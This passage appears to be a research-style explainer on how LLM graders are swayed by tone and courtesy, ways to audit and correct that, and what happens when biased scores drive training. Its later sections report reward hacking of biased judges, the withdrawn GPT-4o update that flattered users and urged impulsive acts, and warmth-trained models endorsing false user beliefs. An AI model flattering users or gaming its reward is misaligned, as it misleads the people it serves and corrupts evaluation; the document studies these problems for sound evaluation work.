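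A strong warning can also make a judge stop noticing real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges five sets of instructions, from a plain request for the better answer to a strict order to ignore citations and other presentation. They used two kinds of pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion:

- In 100 "soft" pairs, a plain answer was slightly more specific than one with citations. Human annotators called nearly all of these ties.
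- In 100 "moderate" pairs, the answer with citations left out a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of them.

With the plain request, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer with citations in 50.5% of the soft comparisons. Stronger warnings cut this to zero. But the moderate pairs had hardly any such errors to correct, and the warnings made the judges less accurate on them. When told to put correctness first and use complete reasoning to break ties, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time.

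That last figure is less alarming than it looks because GPT-5.5 was following the strictest instructions, which told judges to ignore detail in the reasoning and declare a tie when both conclusions were correct. The 71.5% is more worrying because the instructions used for that result explicitly allowed judges to take the missing step into account.

Accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed at 93% or more, so a developer who checked only obvious cases would miss the damage. In the sale, a judge might still prefer 80 to 95 but start calling 80 and 84 a tie. The developer should therefore state in the warning which differences still count, and test it on pairs with small but real price differences.

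### Separate scores with anchored levels

Instead of asking a grader to suppress its reaction to tone, a developer can give the reaction a column of its own. The grader receives one message and a scale for each quality, with a written description (an *anchor*) for each level. Courtesy might have three levels:

- 0: the message insults or scolds the recipient
- 1: it does neither, and contains no thanks, apology or polite request
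- 2: it contains thanks, an apology or a polite request, and no insult

The grader scores substance and courtesy in separate sessions, because separate boxes on one form aren't enough to keep the scores independent. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, raters also marked irrelevant answers down for factuality.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that the halo effect halved when a judge scored each quality of an essay in a separate call. He measured the effect by how closely a judge's scores for different qualities moved together beyond what the essays explained. This directly supports using separate sessions, though the result comes from an exploratory part of the study.

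Scoring traits separately doesn't necessarily improve agreement with people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that good agreement on overall essay scores did not always extend to individual traits. For the traits, short keyword prompts generally worked better than longer rubrics. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges read criteria both one at a time and all at once, and reached the same main conclusions either way. On one set of chatbot replies, four automatic judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human labels, so agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right.

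Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, is the clearest case of agreement and bias moving in different directions. He measured agreement with human preferences and also how much judges favoured Markdown formatting when the content was identical (from 0 for no net preference to 1 for always choosing Markdown). The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Instructions | Agreement with people | Preference for Markdown |
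|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 58.0% | 0.68 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | 0.49 |
| Reasoning, five-part rubric and both answer orders | 69.5% | 0.73 |

The combined method agreed with people most often but was also the most biased, so a developer who wanted to remove the effect of style would not choose it. Using the rubric alone raised Claude's agreement by only two points, which could be chance.

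One possible reason is that the judge gave its verdict separately and could disregard its own rubric scores. If the verdict is supposed to follow from the scores, software should calculate it.

Even the labels on a scale can affect the scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores when the researchers listed the levels in a different order or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering while keeping the descriptions, and found that this affected every judge it tested to some degree. Developers should choose one format before grading begins and use it for every agent they compare.

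### Severity and the politeness of the judge's instructions

Two graders can agree about which messages are better and still give very different scores. In Sunkavalli's study, the average scores of 12 judges spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A grader's tendency to score high or low is called *severity*.

The tone of a judge's own instructions can alter its severity. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (September 2026), Zhang and Li had eight models rate the relevance of search results on a scale from 0 to 3. The scoring rules stayed the same, but the surrounding request ranged from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to "I would be incredibly grateful". They tested five levels of politeness, with three wordings of each, on 3,498 query-passage pairs. The three most expensive models rated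 a 40% sample.

Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern in how it responded to the tone of the instructions. With neutral instructions, it scored passages an average of 0.54 points higher than people did. Both very rude and very polite instructions made it stricter, and its agreement with people (weighted kappa) rose from 0.43 to about 0.48. Most other models changed little, and one of the larger drops came from a single odd wording.

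Zhang and Li explain the pattern with a simple formula. Let Δ be the judge's average score under neutral instructions minus the human average, and *D* the change in its average under a new tone. The change in its distance from the human average is

*A* = |Δ + *D*| − |Δ|

If *A* is negative, the judge's scores have moved closer to people's, and agreement should rise. For example, if a judge is 0.5 points too generous and rudeness lowers its scores by 0.2, then *A* = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the judge was already 0.1 points too strict, the same drop gives *A* = 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, and agreement should fall. Across seven of the models, the predicted relationship held even when Zhang and Li measured *A* and the change in agreement on different queries (a rank correlation of −0.68).

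A judge can agree more closely with human scores without becoming more perceptive. Suppose people score three passages 0, 1 and 2, and a judge scores them 1, 2 and 3. The judge has the order right but matches none of the human scores. If it lowers every score by one point, it matches all three, and the order stays the same because each score changed by the same amount.

Real shifts aren't perfectly even. With only four possible scores, a small shift lowers the scores of passages near a boundary and leaves the others unchanged, which creates and breaks ties. Zhang and Li found that the quality of the top ten results changed by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correlation between one ranking and its neutral version was only 0.74. The rude requests also discouraged explanations, so tone may not be the only cause.

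A change in a judge's severity is much easier to handle than a preference for courteous messages. The change affects every message's score, so it largely cancels out when a developer compares agents that the same judge scored under the same instructions. A preference for courtesy raises only the courteous agents' scores, so it changes the comparison.

A judge's severity still matters when there is a pass mark. Sunkavalli corrects for this by having people score 30 to 100 examples and adjusting the judge's average to match theirs. In the worst case he tested, this cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. The adjustment can't correct disagreements about particular essays, and it wouldn't remove a bonus for courtesy.

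### Yes-or-no criteria tied to the text

A checklist replaces the grader's overall impression with narrow yes-or-no questions. The developer writes the questions, and the grader answers each one and quotes the words that support the answer. Software then adds up the results. For the sale, the questions might include "Does the message name a price?", "Does that price leave the buyer at least 15 units?" and "Is every factual claim true?", so a message would earn no credit on them for expressing thanks.

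Models can grade nearly as well as experts when the questions are narrow. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses criteria written by professionals, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts slightly more than two experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.605 and 0.589). *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement with people was about 20 points higher for yes-or-no grading than for grading with a middle option for partial credit. Part of that gain is due to chance, since two graders who choose at random agree more often when there are only two choices.

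The evidence for checklists is weaker when they are compared directly with ordinary grading. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six ways, each with eight judges. Using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent significantly improved comparisons between two answers in 20 of the 48 combinations of checklist method and judge, but it brought no significant improvement when judges scored one answer at a time. Criteria written by experts might do better.

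A checklist also measures only what its author thought to include. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding when they introduce irrelevant criteria. Judges can also be too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the judges confirmed 89–98% of the failures that experts had marked but were less willing than the experts to accept that an answer met a criterion.

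For negotiation, the main drawback of a yes-or-no checklist is the cut-off. Prices of 80 and 85 both get a "yes" because they leave the buyer at least 15 units, while 86 fails. A number that software can calculate shouldn't be reduced to a yes-or-no question. Putting the question "Is the message cooperative?" on a checklist wouldn't improve it, because the grader could still answer it by tone.

### Extracting the offer into a table

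The next step is to hide the message from the grader. One model reads the message and fills in a fixed set of fields, such as price, conditions, deadline, factual claims, promises, threats and stated certainty. A different model or a program then grades the completed fields.

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this on the pairs that strict warnings had turned into ties. A judge rewrote both answers as records of their conclusions, supporting facts, reasoning and missing support, without citations or source names, and then compared the records. The five judges chose the better answer in 96.5–100% of comparisons and never chose the worse one with citations. The choice of fields matters a great deal, because a simpler record that kept only what mattered for correctness could still lose the difference in reasoning.

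These figures don't show that the grading step works well, because the first step may already have identified the worse answer by listing missing support in one field. The method also costs five to six times as much as a single judgement, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices.

The extractor still reads the tone, which can affect its entries. It might record "Could we say 80?" as a tentative offer and "80." as a final one, although neither message includes that information. It can also record a vague friendly remark as a promise, which was a risk in the public-goods experiments too. Requiring a quotation for every entry makes such errors easier to spot. Extracting each message separately also helps, because the extractor then can't adjust one record to contrast with the other.

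### Rewriting every message in a neutral register

When content doesn't fit into fields, a developer can have a model rewrite every message in the same plain style before grading. "Thank you for your patience with this. Could we say 80?" might become "The seller asks whether the buyer would agree to 80."

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses a strict method to separate content from tone in pairs of short answers. A model writes both answers in the same style, marks the part that contains the actual answer, and makes everything else identical. Further checks test whether the two texts match outside the marked parts. This works when the substance is a single word or phrase, but two negotiation messages can differ in price, reasons and conditions at once, which may leave little to match.

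Rewriting won't help much if tone wasn't the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 solutions by pupils that judges had scored at least two points wrong and rewrote them in a standard format. The judges still got 88.9% of them badly wrong. Since the paper selected the worst failures, even the small improvement might partly come from scoring the solutions again.

The bigger danger is a rewrite that changes the offer, such as one that turns "I can probably deliver by Friday" into "Delivery is on Friday", or "80, or I sell to someone else" into "The seller proposes 80". Before the rewrite, somebody should list the hedges, conditions, deadlines and threats in the original. Afterward, they should compare that list with one that a second reader makes from the rewrite alone. This is safer than asking whether the two versions "mean the same", because readers in the Werewolf study could seldom agree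 on that.

### Comparing with a reference

A grader that has a correct answer to compare against has less reason to rely on tone. The developer supplies this reference answer, and the grader scores each message by how closely its substance matches. If the grader is comparing two messages, it may declare a tie when both match equally well.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested what makes a rubric useful. Six inexpensive judges graded answers to 12 exam questions with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Lin had no human graders, so the study shows that judges with a reference agree with each other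 but doesn't establish whether their scores are correct.

For factual claims, this suggests that a developer should spend more effort on the answer key than on elaborate criteria. The key should be a list of facts rather than a model message, because a judge may otherwise reward messages for sounding like the model message. The developer should also be careful about including numbers, such as scores, in the key. Li, Dou and colleagues found that adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 points changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores, though some of those changes could have been improvements.

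A fair price is harder to look up. Using 80 as the reference in the sale would treat an even split as the right outcome, which the seller's owner might dispute. A table of what each side gains at every price can serve as the reference without that assumption.

A rule that declares ties too broadly can hide useful verdicts. Soumik showed judges each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. On pairs where one answer was clearly better, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie should mean that the offers are equally good, and pairs whose verdicts differ between orders should be recorded separately as "inconsistent".

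### Scoring actions and payoffs

When the software records every move, a program can calculate most of the score from the log of moves and the table of payoffs, which show what each action gave the other party. A reader looks at the messages only to find specific commitments, which the program then checks against the moves using measures such as the promise-keeping rate.

Courtesy can affect this score only through the list of commitments or through its real effect on the other side. The score works only where someone knows the payoffs. These are stated for the sale, but not when a customer asks for help with a broken phone.

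Results also depend on luck and on the other party. If a buyer rejects a fair offer out of spite, the realised gain is zero, so both the gain the agent offered and the realised gain are worth scoring. An agent can also lie or insult people without changing any payoff, so honesty and abuse need their own checks.

### A scoring sheet for the four messages

These procedures work well together. For the four messages in the sale, software can calculate the buyer's gain as 100 minus the price. One grader checks the claims against the known values and lists any commitments, and another scores courtesy on the three-level scale.

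| Message | Gain offered to buyer | Truthfulness | Commitments | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous 80 | 20 | "Even split" is true | Proposes a sale at 80 | 2 |
| Blunt 80 | 20 | "Even split" is true | Proposes a sale at 80 | 1 |
| Courteous 95 | 5 | No factual claim | Proposes a sale at 95 | 2 |
| Blunt 95 | 5 | No factual claim | Proposes a sale at 95 | 1 |

"No factual claim" is a separate entry so that a message doesn't get full marks for honesty just because it makes no claims. If the courteous offer of 95 were also described as an even split, the truthfulness entry would change to "false" and the others would stay the same. None of the messages contains a threat to leave or a promise to hold the price. The grader can note the softer wording "Could we say" beside the commitment entry without treating it as a promise.

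Now suppose that another grader gives each message a single score out of 10 for "cooperativeness":

| | Price 80 | Price 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 9 | 7 |
| Blunt | 6 | 4 |

Like Bob earlier, this grader rates the courteous 95 above the blunt 80. If one agent sends the courteous 95 and its rival sends the blunt 80, the developer sees only scores of 7 and 6, which don't look suspicious.

### Auditing the scores with tone-swapped copies

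Swapping the tones reveals the problem. The first agent's offer of 95 scores 4 when blunt, and its rival's offer of 80 scores 9 when courteous. A one-point lead has become a five-point deficit, and neither agent has changed its price. The audit has five steps:

1. Sample messages from every agent, including some with small differences in substance.
2. Make a copy of each in the opposite tone and check its substance, as for any matched pair. Adding or deleting only the thanks gives a cleaner pair than also changing "80." to "Could we say 80?"
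3. Mix the copies with the originals and grade them in separate sessions. Grade some unchanged messages twice as a control.
4. Subtract each blunt score from its courteous counterpart, column by column.
5. Rank the agents again with the tones swapped, and count how many pairs of agents change places.

The courtesy scores should differ between the copies; if they don't, the tone swap has failed. The scores for gain, truthfulness and commitments should differ no more than they do when the grader scores the same message twice. If the grader accepts "That is an even split" in the courteous copy but calls it unsupported in the blunt one, tone has affected the truthfulness score. When a model writes the copies, RATE's double rewrite is worth the extra step.

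A developer has to repeat the audit after changing the judge. All five model changes Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Those figures are for changes in severity, or how harshly the judge scores, and detecting a small preference for courtesy could take more examples.

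### Giving courtesy a weight in advance

Courtesy should count toward a score when the recipient's experience is part of the job. It should count less, or not at all, when the score measures accuracy or how a known gain is divided. A customer-service agent that correctly refuses a refund but calls the customer an idiot has done the job badly. If the score already includes whether the customer comes back, there is no need to add a separate bonus for courtesy.

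To declare the weight, the developer writes down the formula before anyone sees the scores. Let *S* be the buyer's gain divided by 20, with a maximum of 1, so that 80 scores 1 and 95 scores 0.25. Let *C* be the courtesy level divided by 2, and *w* its weight. If there are no false claims or broken commitments, the total is

total = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wC*

If tone has a weight of 20%, the courteous and blunt offers of 80 score 1.0 and 0.9, and the courteous and blunt offers of 95 score 0.4 and 0.3. Courtesy then decides only between equal offers. The courteous 95 would outscore the blunt 80 only if tone had a weight above 60%, and a developer would at least have to defend that choice openly.

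Some failures shouldn't be offset by high scores on other qualities. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, publishes the weight of each quality but also fails a system automatically under certain conditions, whatever its other scores. A seller's agent could fail automatically for lying about the price or insulting the buyer. The developer should publish the separate scores along with the total, so that readers who would weight courtesy differently can recalculate the total.

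## What happens when tone-sensitive scores are used in training

A grader who gives an extra point for courtesy will rank some messages in the wrong order. If a developer trains a model on those scores, the model learns to write whatever earns the extra point.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the training software makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn only from replies it writes. This favours tone over content, because a model can sound confident about anything but may rarely produce the right answer to a hard question.

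Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time and sounds confident 50% of the time, and that the two are unrelated. The grader gives 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point for confidence. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards a feature is

push = points × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is how often the feature already appears. The push towards correct answers is 3 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.03, while the push towards confidence is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Confidence gets about eight times the push for a third of the points. The push fades only once nearly every reply sounds confident.

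Even a tie-break can have a large effect. In a popular method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the software compares each score with the group's average. The original version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Take Ann, who adds 0.1 points for courtesy, and Bob, who adds 2.5. If a seller's agent writes eight messages that all offer 80, four courteous and four blunt, then each courteous message gets

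Ann: 0.05 / 0.05 = +1

Bob: 1.25 / 1.25 = +1

The training signal is identical. Ann's tone preference was too weak to make her score a bad offer above a good one, but when the offers are all the same, the model can learn only about tone from her scores. If the prices varied too, it would mostly learn about prices.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task better. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason to worry about biased judges, since a model trained on the judges' scores may learn to exploit the bias.

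### Training a model on an empathy score

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may make models more assertive. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested the loop more directly in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rewarded a model for empathy and then checked what else changed.

The training used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with prompts sampled from a set of emotional conversations. For each prompt, the model wrote eight completions, each with a short analysis of the user's feelings followed by a reply. A second model scored how well the analysis captured the user's view, how warmly the reply was worded and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores with a smaller one for general quality (including accuracy) and a penalty for very long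 completions.

The model's empathy score on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.35 to 0.29, and its score on the MASK honesty test fell from 0.26 to 0.20. Its mathematics score didn't change, and its coding score rose slightly.

We would expect this result from the loop, but the evidence is weak. Shi and colleagues trained one model once and did not train a comparison model on a neutral reward. The MASK test has only 125 questions, so a drop of 0.06 is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The TriviaQA drop is about two standard errors, but that test requires an exact match, so a model can lose the point for wording a correct answer differently.

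The accuracy part of the reward offered little protection because the scoring model had no reference answers to check against. The prompts were also about feelings, so they gave the model being trained little practice at recalling facts.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

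In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI partly blamed the update's new reward signal, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had already said in its first statement that it relied too much on short-term feedback and that the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

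According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked the new version in side-by-side trials and OpenAI released it. If those users favored answers that agreed with them, as users giving thumbs-up ratings did, the trials had the same bias as the reward and couldn't have exposed the problem.

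"Sycophancy" is a loose word for several things here, and only one of them is tone. Imagine a user who plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant:

- *Agreement* is substance. "Correct decision. Invest." is cold, but it endorses the plan.
- *Flattery* is also substance, since "You have a rare gift for business" makes a claim about the user.
- *Warmth* is tone. "I can see why you want to help him, but you could lose everything you've saved" is warm and disagrees.

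OpenAI's description covers all three, but the agreement was the dangerous part. Thumbs-up ratings could have rewarded agreement even without a friendly tone, as the quality ratings did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

The episode is therefore good evidence that rewarding users' approval can make a model agree too much, but weaker evidence that warmth was responsible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects", but separating the effect of warmth from that of rewarding approval would take an experiment that makes a model warmer without rewarding agreement.

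### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher came close to training models on tone-sensitive scores in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then trained five finished models further on the rewrites, a step called fine-tuning. No grader scored the models' replies during this training, so any harm had to come from imitating the warm replies.

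The researchers tested each model before and after training. Errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge (TriviaQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to each test's original error rate. It reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London", and 11.9 when the user sounded sad.

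The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points, which has become the headline figure, evidently describes the worse combinations of model and question, not a typical result.

GPT-4o also marked the answers, which is a concern because judges can be biased against emotional wording. But these questions have definite answers, which leaves less room for tone to affect the marks, and the researchers checked a sample of them against human marks.

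They also tested several other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safeguards.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** The warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.
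- **Fine-tuning itself.** The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The change in their errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

The cold models are the most important control, and the way the researchers made the cold training data strengthens it. In the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they report making the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold replies had been through GPT-4o twice, much like the second rewrite in RATE. If GPT-4o had lost facts while adding warmth, those facts would usually be missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models did well.

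The control has two weaknesses. The instructions for the cold replies also asked for concise, information-focused text, which could improve accuracy by itself. The researchers also fine-tuned the cold version of GPT-4o with a lower learning rate than the warm one, so the cold training may have changed the model less. They used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of the open models, so the second problem doesn't affect those results.

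A larger concern is that the warm replies may have differed in more than tone. GPT-4o's instructions for writing them included "Acknowledging and validating their feelings". A model trained on replies that validate feelings could easily learn to endorse beliefs as well, though the two are different. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney replaced. The training may have taught the model phrases of agreement as well as a friendly manner.

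### Does ordinary fine-tuning do the same damage?

Shi and colleagues argue that the main cause is the conversations themselves, not warmth. Old ChatGPT conversations look very different from exam questions, so fine-tuning on them could make a model worse at exams whatever their tone. To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, another on warm rewrites, and a third on "adaptive" rewrites, whose tone depended on the request.

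Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 0.14 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.16 on MASK after training on the original replies, even though nobody had made them warmer. But Qwen3-8B's MASK score rose by 0.32 after the same training, so this training doesn't always lower scores.

The Llama mathematics result is hard to interpret. The model scored only 0.39 before the training, and replacing its short system prompt with a long, warm one raised that by 0.26, to 0.65. The drop of 0.14 may therefore partly reflect how the model set out its work rather than how well it could do mathematics.

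The best way to isolate the effect of warmth is to subtract the score after training on original replies from the score after training on warm rewrites. The table shows this difference for the four tests that both teams used. Negative numbers mean that warmth lowered the score.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.09 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
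| MASK | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The average is slightly above zero, so warm rewrites did no more harm overall than the original replies. This result challenges Ibrahim and colleagues, who had no models trained on unaltered replies.

It doesn't refute them, though. Only the warm replies had been through a rewriter, and rewriters tend to fix other faults, such as typos. If the rewriting improved the replies and the warmth made them worse, the two effects could cancel out. Including a set of neutral paraphrases would have separated the two effects.

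The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues turned TruthfulQA and MedQA into multiple-choice tests, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a multiple-choice knowledge test as a control, and scores on it barely differed for four of their five models. A model that has learned to avoid contradicting people may still choose the right answer when nobody has told it which answer they prefer.

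Shi and colleagues also question the automatic measure that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track warmth. It compares how likely a text is after "My friend said" with how likely it is after "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues tested it on pairs of replies, it agreed with people only 31% of the time about which reply was more empathetic. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing long empathetic replies with very short neutral ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had also confirmed with human raters that their models seemed warmer, so the models probably were warmer, even though the measure may be poor.

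### Warm replies to every question

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues chose 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout, and the other was direct for mathematics and law, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Training did much less general damage than in the first experiment, which fits the idea that mismatched conversations caused much of the damage there.

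The honesty scores are less favourable to warmth. A typical MASK prompt is a request for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax, and a model loses credit if it asserts something it doesn't otherwise claim to believe.

| Model | MASK score before training | After uniformly warm training | After adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
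| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models scored lower after uniformly warm training than before it, and lower than after adaptive training. The adaptive versions also scored higher on MASK in the first experiment, where both sets of replies were rewrites of the same text. The gap for DeepSeek in the second experiment could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for six results in the same direction.

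The pattern is specific to honesty. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the uniformly warm versions in the second experiment did as well as the adaptive ones or better. The pattern also can't be attributed to tone alone, because GPT-4o wrote fresh replies for each set, and a "firm" reply to a mistaken user may have contained a correction that the warm one left out. No version was trained on neutral replies, so we can't tell how much of the drop fine-tuning on these examples would have caused regardless of tone.

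Both papers also report performance losses that training data can't explain, because they came from system prompts. A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't make the model forget anything. When Shi and colleagues replaced a minimal prompt with the warm prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score fell from 0.73 to 0.62 and Llama's MedQA score fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Ibrahim and colleagues also found losses from warm prompts, though they were smaller and less consistent than those from fine-tuning.

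Warm prompts don't always lower scores. The same warm prompt raised Llama's mathematics score sharply and GPT-4o-mini's MASK score from 0.12 to 0.44. But the losses in other cases are hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' claim that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause.

Both teams are probably partly right. Fine-tuning on old conversations can damage a small model whatever their tone, and telling a model to be warm in every situation can make it less accurate or less honest. Neither result implies that a warm reply must be worse. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

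A better test would be to train the same models on the original replies, neutral paraphrases, warm versions and cold versions, with identical settings and several runs of each, and then ask them open questions with and without a false belief. It should also use newer models, since both teams fine-tuned models that were well behind the best available by the time they published.

### Teaching a grader to discount tone

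A developer can also correct a grader's bias before using its scores in training. Zhou and colleagues do this with *bias-aware training*. They create pairs of replies in which the worse one has a feature that might sway the grader, such as confident or cheerful wording, and train the grader to prefer the better one.

The training depends on the type of judge. For generative judges, Zhou and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for judging well. For reward models, they use contrastive learning, which pushes the better reply's score above the worse one's. Consider a grader that gives the blunt offer of 80 a score of 6 and the courteous offer of 95 a score of 7. The simplest loss for such a pair is

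loss = −ln σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply)

It starts at 1.31 and would fall to 0.31 if the two scores changed places.

Zhou and colleagues report that this training substantially reduced bias in both kinds of judge while "largely preserving general evaluation capability". The word "largely" suggests that ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

There is a risk that such a judge learns to dislike the tone instead of ignoring it. Suppose the better reply leads by 2 points on substance, and the grader adds *b* points for courtesy. If the worse reply is always the courteous one, the loss is −ln σ(2 − *b*):

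| Points for courtesy (*b*) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.05 |

The loss keeps falling after the bias is gone, so training favors scores that penalize courtesy. Adding pairs in which the courteous reply is the better one would counter this.

JudgeBiasBench is poorly suited to detecting this because, as in the assertiveness test by Yin and colleagues, the worse reply always has the more appealing tone. Accuracy on ordinary preference data is a useful check, since good answers often sound confident and a judge that penalized them for that should lose accuracy.

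Other methods change the reward model's structure or its internal representation of a reply. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work that separates length from quality within the part of the model that produces the score. Developers could try this with tone by giving the reward model separate outputs for tone and quality, and training the quality output to be uncorrelated with tone. They would then use only the quality output as the reward.

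Two replies with the same substance should get the same score, and matched pairs test whether they do. A rule against any correlation between score and confidence would be too strict, because it could forbid even a perfect measure of correctness. If 80% of confident answers and 60% of hedged answers are correct, such a measure averages 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so it is correlated with confidence.

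### Could a grader stop noticing honest hedges?

Even the better rule can fail if whoever builds the pairs misclassifies hedges. Zhou and colleagues define assertiveness bias as a preference for confident answers over hedged ones. Calling this preference a bias makes sense for arithmetic, but a judge that learned to ignore hedges in every subject would treat "The battery will last two years" and "The battery will probably last two years" as the same claim.

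Training with such a judge would not reward a model for being honest about its uncertainty. Suppose the claim about the battery has a 70% chance of being true. Under the squared-error score used earlier for the financial advisers, the flat statement has an expected error of 0.30, and a "probably" that means 70% has an expected error of 0.21. A judge that took the hedge into account would reward the model for including it. A judge that ignored the hedge would give both versions the same score, so even a small penalty for length could teach the model to drop the word. Ignoring hedges is better than rewarding bluster, but the model could still end up sounding surer than it should.

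The risk is greatest for predictions and for questions the model can't answer reliably, where users most need hedges. A developer could test for it with claims whose odds are known, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of seven red balls and three blue ones. The grader would score "The ball will be red", "The ball will probably be red" and "The ball will probably be blue", and the second should score highest. A grader that scores the first highest still rewards overconfidence, and one that scores the first two equally no longer takes the hedge into account.
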